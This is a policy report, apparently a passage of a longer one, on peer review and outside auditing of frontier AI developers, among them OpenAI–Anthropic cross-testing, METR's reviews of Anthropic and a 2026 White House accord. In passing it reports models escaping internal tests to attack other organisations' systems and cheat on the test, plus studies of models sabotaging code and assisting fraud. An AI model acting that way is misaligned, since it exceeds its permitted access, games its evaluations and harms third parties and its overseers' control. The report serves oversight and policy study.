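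OpenAI also wanted more standard testing software to make future rounds easier, and noted that government institutes and other independent evaluators could help. Anthropic later released Petri, a free tool listed on its *Alignment Science Blog* that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. Petri makes it easier for one company to test another's models, but nothing on the blog suggests that Anthropic built it because of the exercise.

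### The dispute over access

At the end of July 2025, between the tests and their publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. A spokesperson gave a reason unrelated to the joint tests, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its service to "build a competing product", according to the WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

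OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety, according to American Bazaar. An OpenAI spokesperson defended this as industry-standard benchmarking that also helped improve safety (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic replied that it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

Anthropic was willing to allow much of what OpenAI said it had been doing. The companies differed on whether OpenAI had also used Claude to help build a rival product. The public statements don't settle this, and it would be hard to settle anyway, because an engineer who compares code written by Claude with code written by GPT-5 learns about both safety and how to compete.

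The companies still published their results four weeks after the dispute. But the dispute showed that a developer under review can withdraw a reviewer's access whenever it believes the reviewer has misused that access. A developer could also withdraw access because it expects a bad report. The chemical distributors' association dealt with this problem by expelling members that refused to admit auditors, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no such association.

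### Zaremba's proposal and the second deal

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, called for AI companies to test the safety of their rivals' models. Zaremba told TechCrunch that such collaboration was becoming more important now that AI had reached a "consequential" stage of development, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Çıtak (2025) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic jointly tested Claude, GPT models* that he also stressed the need for industry-wide safety standards.

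Routine testing would show whether companies act on the weaknesses found in their models, which the single round in 2025 could not. In a second round, Anthropic could have tested GPT-5 in the same way as GPT-4o to check OpenAI's claims of improvement, and OpenAI could have checked whether Claude still refused so many questions.

The companies nearly held a second round in 2026. They and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for flaws and dangers, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* and the summary in 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each would have had API access to the other's released models, but not its unreleased ones, and both would have promised not to keep the other's data. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), which draws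 on a summary of the reporting, the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. There is no sign that they had revived it by December 2026, or that other developers had joined a similar exercise.

Ehsan suggests two explanations. One is commercial secrecy. Testers learn where a rival's model is strong and where its safeguards fail, and they could also use its answers to train a cheaper imitation (distillation). This would explain why the draft deal excluded unreleased models and forbade keeping data. It explains the deal's collapse less convincingly, because any customer could already collect answers from the released models. Testers would have learned more with safeguards relaxed, but the companies had accepted that risk in 2025.

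The other explanation is legal liability. If a rival warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous and the company sells it anyway, the warning could become evidence in a lawsuit. This gives companies a strong reason to act on warnings, but also a reason to refuse reviews that might produce them. Ehsan argues that requiring every developer to take part would remove the advantage of staying out. The liability explanation is plausible, though nobody has reported that liability ended the talks. The nuclear operators reduced the problem by keeping INPO's reports confidential, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not do with theirs in 2025.

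Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, went further in July 2026 by calling for rival companies to review the most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. At a conference that September, Musk said that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers could all take part, instead of each assessing its own models. He thought they could start quickly, without waiting for a new regulator, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan.

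Testing before release would be much more useful, because a company can still delay the model or add safeguards. But Musk is probably too optimistic about how soon this could happen. Two companies that had already tested each other once, without apparent harm to either, couldn't reach a deal that covered only released models. An agreement among six or more companies, some of them in China, would have to protect more valuable secrets.

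Developers can also test rivals' released models without a deal. In one study, participants in a research programme run by Anthropic worked with another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, to create more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to choose between conflicting principles. They found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that included Anthropic researchers, described cases of frontier models sabotaging code and assisting with fraud. Work like this may find as much as the 2025 exercise did. A deal adds relaxed safeguards for the tests and, if both sides take it seriously, an agreement in advance to consider each other's findings.

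### What the tests left out

Neither company examined whether the other's safety framework set sensible thresholds, or whether the other had kept its promises about testing and security. Answering those questions would have required internal records and interviews with staff, as in an INPO plant review, and an API provides neither. A model can also do well on every test while its developer breaks its own framework, for example by leaving the weights poorly protected against theft.

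Because the exercise relaxed safeguards outside the models, it also couldn't show how well those safeguards work. Anthropic's framework relies partly on one such safeguard, its classifiers. To check them, OpenAI would have had to attack Claude with all its safeguards on.

The exercise also left out unreleased models, which can be dangerous before any customer uses them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on the test. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the models included the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. The terms of the 2025 exercise and of the abandoned 2026 deal would each have let Anthropic examine GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model.

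## Outside reviewers of AI developers' frameworks and risk reports

A developer can show a non-profit information it would not show a rival, because the non-profit has no competing model to improve. Some non-profits grade developers' safety frameworks from the published text alone, but METR has worked inside Anthropic, with access to data on models the company had not released.

### Twelve frameworks on 65 criteria

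In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. The researchers all worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths.

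A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% if it covers it partially, 50% if it covers it moderately well, and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Saying the company "may consider" something scores lower than committing to do it. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI came second at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the median of the twelve companies was 18%. Using the same weights, Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the highest existing score on every criterion would score 54% overall.

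| Heading | Median | Best single company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

This initially seems promising for peer review, since even Anthropic could gain 20 points by copying others, and a typical company could triple its score. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive in charge of risk, while the median was 0%. Meta scored highest on risk modelling, at 41%, because it describes the steps that could lead to a catastrophe.

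But the frameworks are public. Any developer can already copy Anthropic's definition of that executive's job, so ignorance can't explain much of the gap. More likely, companies don't want the expense, or don't want to make a promise that a regulator could enforce. Peer review would help with this mainly by making each company explain why it hadn't adopted a rival's better practice. Companies could still learn a lot from it about what the frameworks leave out, such as how much a safeguard costs and whether it works.

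Developers also lack a lot that none of them could teach the others. No company scored above 10% for trying to discover unidentified kinds of risk, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. The 54% is probably slightly too high as well, because it uses the highest of twelve scores on every criterion and so includes any that the researchers set too high.

### What a document can't show

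Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A developer could earn a high mark for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would never reach it. It could also earn a high mark for promising outside audits, even if it then chose an incompetent auditor.

A good document also doesn't mean that the company follows it. xAI released its model Grok 4 without publishing a report on its test results, although the company had committed to sharing such results. xAI's draft framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, in August 2025, no longer contained the thresholds. Reviews can also underrate a company, since a careful one that publishes little will get a low score.

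Reviewers who measure different things get different rankings. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework makes firmer commitments, but AI Lab Watch, which also looks at what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic's score from Stelling and colleagues is out of date because it is for the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company has since replaced. The score for G42, an Emirati company that came third, is open to question because SaferAI helped it write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this and published the reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 too generously.

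### Whether companies act on bad grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, has published its AI Safety Index repeatedly, so it is possible to see what happened after companies got bad grades. A panel of experts grades each company from A to F on a range of subjects, including its framework, its current safety record and its plans for controlling much more capable systems. These were the overall grades of the three highest-ranked developers in the first three editions:

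| Developer | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C |

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's grades improved in both later editions, as we would expect if companies respond to criticism. But the institute changed its indicators and some of its panel between editions, so part of the rise may come from the grading. A company can also improve its grade by answering the institute's questionnaire more fully, without changing anything else it does. During the same year, developers also had to prepare for the European code of practice and California's law, which both gave them reasons to document more of what they do.

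Paperwork does less to raise a company's grade for existential safety, which covers its plans for keeping control of AI systems that could outmatch humans. No company got better than a D in this category in either of the 2025 editions. Companies seem to have improved where it was easiest, much as governments in the UN review accept the vaguer recommendations. Because the index covers all the leading developers, there is no ungraded group to show how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

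### METR's earlier reviews

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it argues that its models are safe enough to use. METR first reviewed one in October 2025, when Anthropic gave it both the redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

A later review was much more critical. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey was too small and badly framed to provide much evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It added that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all the work. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other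 evidence that had appeared since.

METR published two versions of this review. One covered the risk report as it stood in April, and the other, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), took into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. This is the clearest sign of a company responding to an outside reviewer, though Anthropic was correcting an argument, which is much easier than adding a safeguard or delaying a model.

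### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing power and staffing, and read the private version of the August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

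METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

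METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. However, one researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", which was left out of the public version. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97,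 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right. The plausible range runs from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. But the public wording implies that Anthropic measured the speed-up and found it safely below the threshold.

Anthropic has a partial defence. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company was comparing its speed with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR's headline figure compares it with Anthropic's past speed. Suppose progress has doubled, from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without that extra help, the speed would be 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.7, and "not yet by a factor of 2" is correct. (The multiple would be somewhat higher if AI was already helping before October 2025.) But Anthropic's threshold refers to compressing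 two years of past progress into one, which is closer to what METR measured.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed little risk of catastrophe. The two disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached an early-warning threshold and how frankly it had described its position.

### What the public couldn't see

Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could disclose the removal, and they published a table of what they could and couldn't discuss. The missing material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

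Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that they made the work harder to check. The explanation is plausible. If this evidence would help OpenAI build models faster, Anthropic could hardly show it to reviewers from OpenAI. Reviewers from rival developers would therefore have lacked most of the evidence that persuaded METR.

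Midway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but a reviewer that needs the company's permission for each question can't assure the public that it examined what mattered most.

### The announcement on November 10

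METR published its findings on November 5. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already written that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR may have influenced Anthropic's statement, but this sequence of events doesn't prove it.

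But Anthropic based the announcement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. It had also been moving in this direction for some time. The private August report had already called a factor of two plausible, and Amodei had warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR published. A company addressing investors also has legal reasons to be careful about what it leaves out.

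But METR had longer than five days to influence the company. Its staff had been asking questions since August, and Anthropic must have seen the findings before publication to redact them. The review may well have sped up the announcement or made a vaguer one harder to defend. We can't tell without knowing what Anthropic planned to announce, and when, before METR got involved.

Because of METR, the public knows that the private report was less confident than the public one. No one outside the company could have discovered that from published documents. METR's findings provide no evidence that Anthropic then did anything about its safeguards that it would not otherwise have done.

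### Options for a compliance review

METR examined particular claims about risk, not Anthropic's compliance with its whole framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe how an outsider could conduct a full compliance review in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Some of them had a stake in the idea because they worked at METR or SaferAI, which might carry out such reviews.

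The reviewer could be one of the Big Four accounting firms, an evaluator such as METR, a consultancy, a law firm, or a specialist in auditing AI or computer security. Accountants know how to audit but not how to test a model for dangerous abilities, while evaluators have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining them for a more ambitious review.

They divide the information reviewers could see into four groups. Structural information includes organisation charts and published policies, and procedural information includes internal reports. Operational information, such as interviews with staff, shows whether people follow the procedures. Technical information includes the company's code and monitoring systems. The options for publication range from complete silence to a detailed report with follow-up actions, and a company could give regulators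 more than it gives the public.

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluator | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| What they see | Structural information | Structural and procedural information, plus interviews | All four groups |
| What the public gets | News that a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
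| What key outsiders get privately | Nothing more | A summary report | Detailed results |
| If the company is not complying | Nothing has to wait | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| How often | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist package would be little more than a formality. An accounting firm would read the developer's organisation chart, and the developer would announce that a review had taken place, but nobody would learn the result. This might be useful as practice, but a developer could go through it every year while violating its framework.

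The more demanding packages also turn the framework into a list of controls, which are specific things a reviewer can check. For example, if a company promises to test its models every six months, the reviewer looks up the test dates. A promise to reduce risk "sufficiently" is harder to check, so drawing up the list would itself expose the vague promises.

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to increase compliance, partly because research in other settings has found that employees perform better when they know an audit is coming. But compulsory outside certification in the chemical industry had no detectable average effect on emissions or accidents. Those certifiers checked management systems, which is roughly what a reviewer limited to structural and procedural information would do.

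### Short tests

Outsiders who test a model before release often have little time. METR (2026), for example, had ten business days of API access to Claude Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off.

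Even a reviewer with enough time may lack tests hard enough to find a model's limits. METR (2026) gave the earlier Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic for that judgment.

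Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing is more advanced than the methods for doing it. Accountants can check a company's books against agreed rules, but nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. This concern applies mostly to judging adequacy, since reviewers don't need new science to check whether a developer ran its tests on time or protected its weights as promised.

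### Money, friendship and access

A reviewer paid by the company it reviews has a reason to be gentle, because a harsh report could lose it the next contract. An accounting firm or consultancy would normally be paid this way. METR avoids this problem by relying on donations. It took no payment for its work at Anthropic, though the company gave it free tokens (the units in which developers charge for using a model). Few reviewers could afford to work unpaid for every developer every year.

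METR has other ties to the industry. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. METR also admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, arguing that an accountant with such ties to a client would often have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

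The first complaint is fair but hard to act on, since the people who understand frontier models well enough to review them mostly know each other. METR's published record is also better than we would expect if Gyges were right. METR called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate and exposed the difference between the two August reports, and a captured reviewer would probably have done neither.

The complaint about access is stronger. METR itself notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even an honest reviewer can feel this pressure and justify a mild report this year as a way to see more next year.

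Anthropic has improved the terms since METR's earlier work. It could veto publication of a review of another part of the August report, although it removed nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In October the company announced that METR staff would get access much like an employee's. Six of them now work in its offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but Anthropic can still require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and attributes the arrangement partly to a pledge to the White House. Having several reviewers would make it harder for a company to quietly punish one of them for an unfavorable report.

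More reviewers also mean more places from which secrets can leak. Homewood and colleagues cite an insider at Amazon Web Services who found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a METR key that let them run up charges on public models. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group got anything sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

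## The 2026 White House accord and the planned industry standards body

METR could review Anthropic only because Anthropic allowed it. On September 29, 2026, six companies promised President Trump that they would hire outside auditors, and three of them are planning an industry body to set standards for such auditors. Neither scheme is reciprocal peer review, since no company would examine another. But the planned body might write the common standard that the industry lacks, and the accord shows how much companies will promise when the government asks for commitments without requiring them.

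### Four promises and no thresholds

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the term Trump wants officials to use for artificial intelligence. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

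*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four commitments. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and will make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of these people and make sure somebody acts on them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

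The outside auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls work, which is more than the chemical industry's certifiers did when they checked only that a company had a management system. But the four commitments include no danger thresholds and no promise to delay a model. A company could drop every threshold from its own safety framework without breaking the accord, as long as it kept monitoring its models and reporting to its board.

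Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It creates no legal duties, though the signatories accepted that turning the commitments into law might later make sense. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

NPR notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Anthropic, for example, was already letting METR review its risk reports. But Anthropic attributed the wider access it gave METR in October partly to its pledge to the White House, so the accord may have had some effect even there. The accord should matter more at companies that had given outsiders less access.

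Mark Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the first draft of the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that he began thinking about a pact the week before, at a state dinner for China's president. He and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had earlier opposed a White House plan for an AI regulator run jointly by government and industry, so the accord's one-page length isn't surprising.

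### What is due and who checks

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the six companies met Trump's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed to. The last column below is an inference from the terms of each promise.

| Due | What each company will do | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The company |
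| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The company and the auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Anyone who reads the announcement |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The internal team and the auditor |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check that it is keeping the accord | The directors |

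The promise about the board is the weakest, because the companies only "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company's deadline for hiring an auditor comes a month before its deadline for having the standards that the auditor would check. The auditor could help write those standards, but would then be judging its own work.

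Each company writes its own minimum standards, so six auditors could approve six very different sets of controls. The auditors review whether a company complies with its own standards, and the company is free to lower them in order to pass.

Everyone who does the checking works for the company, sits on its board or depends on it for a contract. A board committee can still be useful. At Peach Bottom, INPO's letter to the directors helped change a company whose executives had ignored INPO for years, though by then the regulator had shut the plant. But Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so a committee there would find it hard to overrule him.

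Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the government's task force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that he and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Another member is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. The task force has also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

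The task force's charter, adopted on October 15, gives it until about February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. The last of the accord's deadlines will have passed by then, so the task force could consider the companies' performance and recommend legislation if they had done badly. But it didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, and Trump said on the day of the signing that he would "never stifle" AI.

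According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), a company that misses a date faces no penalty. The task force's leaders warned companies in October that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". That warning was mainly about reporting incidents, and the leaders have not announced what they would do to a company that ignored it.

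The deadlines may still influence the companies, because they are public and a company without an auditor on January 1 would look bad beside five that had one. Most of the six will probably meet them, but that would be weak evidence of changed conduct, since a company can meet every deadline by appointing people and publishing a plan. A company could make its promises enforceable by writing them into its safety framework, because California's law requires large developers to comply with their frameworks.

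### From Hassabis's proposal to the planned Authority

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up a standards body to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. Hassabis argued that the industry should provide most of the money because the body would need first-rate researchers and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

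Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a safety standards body when Amodei publicly called on September 12 for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They do not appear to have launched it by early December.

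Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. The two accounts are compatible, since objections from two of the most important companies may have made officials hesitate. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

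The Authority would have four main tasks, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, decide who is qualified to audit models and their developers, and turn the promises developers have already made into specific standards of practice.

For peer review, the Authority's most important work could be turning promises into standards. When OpenAI promises to have "sufficiently minimized" a risk, a reviewer from Anthropic has no standard for judging whether it has. If the Authority defined what counts as sufficient, reviewers could judge whether a framework is adequate as well as whether the company follows it. But the companies that made the vague promises would also define the terms, and they might set the standard at what the least careful of the three already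 does.

It is still unclear whether the Authority would test models itself, which was central to Hassabis's proposal. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does some of this testing now. Some people in the working group think the Center lacks the resources to test increasingly complex models and want to add more tests, but they haven't settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

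The working group has discussed possible leaders including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June. The companies have reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both are experts, but METR might apply to be one of the Authority's approved auditors, and Christiano's board seat ties him to one of the companies the Authority would oversee. Some of the people discussed had not heard from the working group when the report came out.

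### How brokers regulate themselves

FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects the firms and punishes those that break the rules. Its examiners are permanent employees, so unlike peer reviewers, they don't have to worry that a firm they criticise will examine them next year. They have no reason to trade favours, as reviewers from rival companies might, but they can still be too friendly to an industry that pays for their work and may later offer them jobs.

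Federal law also requires almost every firm that deals in securities with the American public to join FINRA, which can fine, suspend or expel its members. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million. A brokerage that leaves or loses its membership can't keep doing business with the public, whereas chemical manufacturers could resign from Responsible Care and stay in business.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules and can overturn its punishments. This protects the public if FINRA is too lenient and protects firms if FINRA treats them unfairly.

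| | FINRA | A typical peer review | The planned Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Permanent staff | Other members, often with a secretariat | Undecided |
| Membership | Compulsory by law | Usually by agreement | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Mostly criticism, sometimes suspension | Not set out |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | Usually none | None planned |

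The plan is therefore not certain to include any of FINRA's four main features. The body will presumably have some permanent staff, since the companies are looking for a chief executive, but those staff might write standards and leave inspections to others. So far the companies have copied FINRA's funding and private status, the parts the industry can arrange on its own.

Only a law can make membership compulsory for every developer. The Authority could fine its members if they signed a contract that allowed it, but a member facing a large fine could leave and keep selling its models. No law directly requires INPO's members to join, but pressure from an insurer and a federal regulator helps keep them in. The Authority would need similar outside pressure. For example, large customers might refuse to buy from developers without an approved auditor, or the White House might tell the accord's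 signatories to use only auditors that the Authority had approved. Nobody has announced either measure.

A government supervisor would also help with antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can punish one another. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of an antitrust case against FINRA's predecessor, largely because the SEC had the power to supervise the challenged conduct. A body run by three AI companies without a government supervisor would have more trouble using that defence, so its lawyers would have a reason to keep the penalties mild.

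Even with all four features, FINRA can fail. Bernard Madoff's firm was a member, and both FINRA and the SEC missed his enormous fraud.

### The dispute over self-policing

Supporters of the accord argue that companies can act sooner than Congress and understand the technology better. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Huang said safety is how companies earn trust and that Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence. NPR quotes Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, who thinks the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety.

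The argument that self-regulation is faster is a good one. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while the draft executive order stalled. But Huang and Zuckerberg had helped block that order, and it is a little self-serving for them to oppose a regulator and then offer self-regulation as the quicker option.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, is sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and points to the recent hacking incidents. The signatories' record supports him. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents. Still, the public knows about many of these cases because the companies reported them, which is what self-regulation is supposed to achieve.

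Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, has a deeper objection. He argues that developers make unsafe decisions because they are racing each other while the public bears the harm, and that only legal liability, regulation and changes to the race itself would reduce the danger. This fits the evidence from Responsible Care, whose members seem to have reduced accidents but not the pollution that mostly hurt their neighbours. An auditor can tell the board that a safeguard is weak, but the developer may still fall behind a rival by fixing it.

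Other critics worry that the rules will protect the companies that write them. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects that a few companies may write them to suit themselves and leave others without a say.

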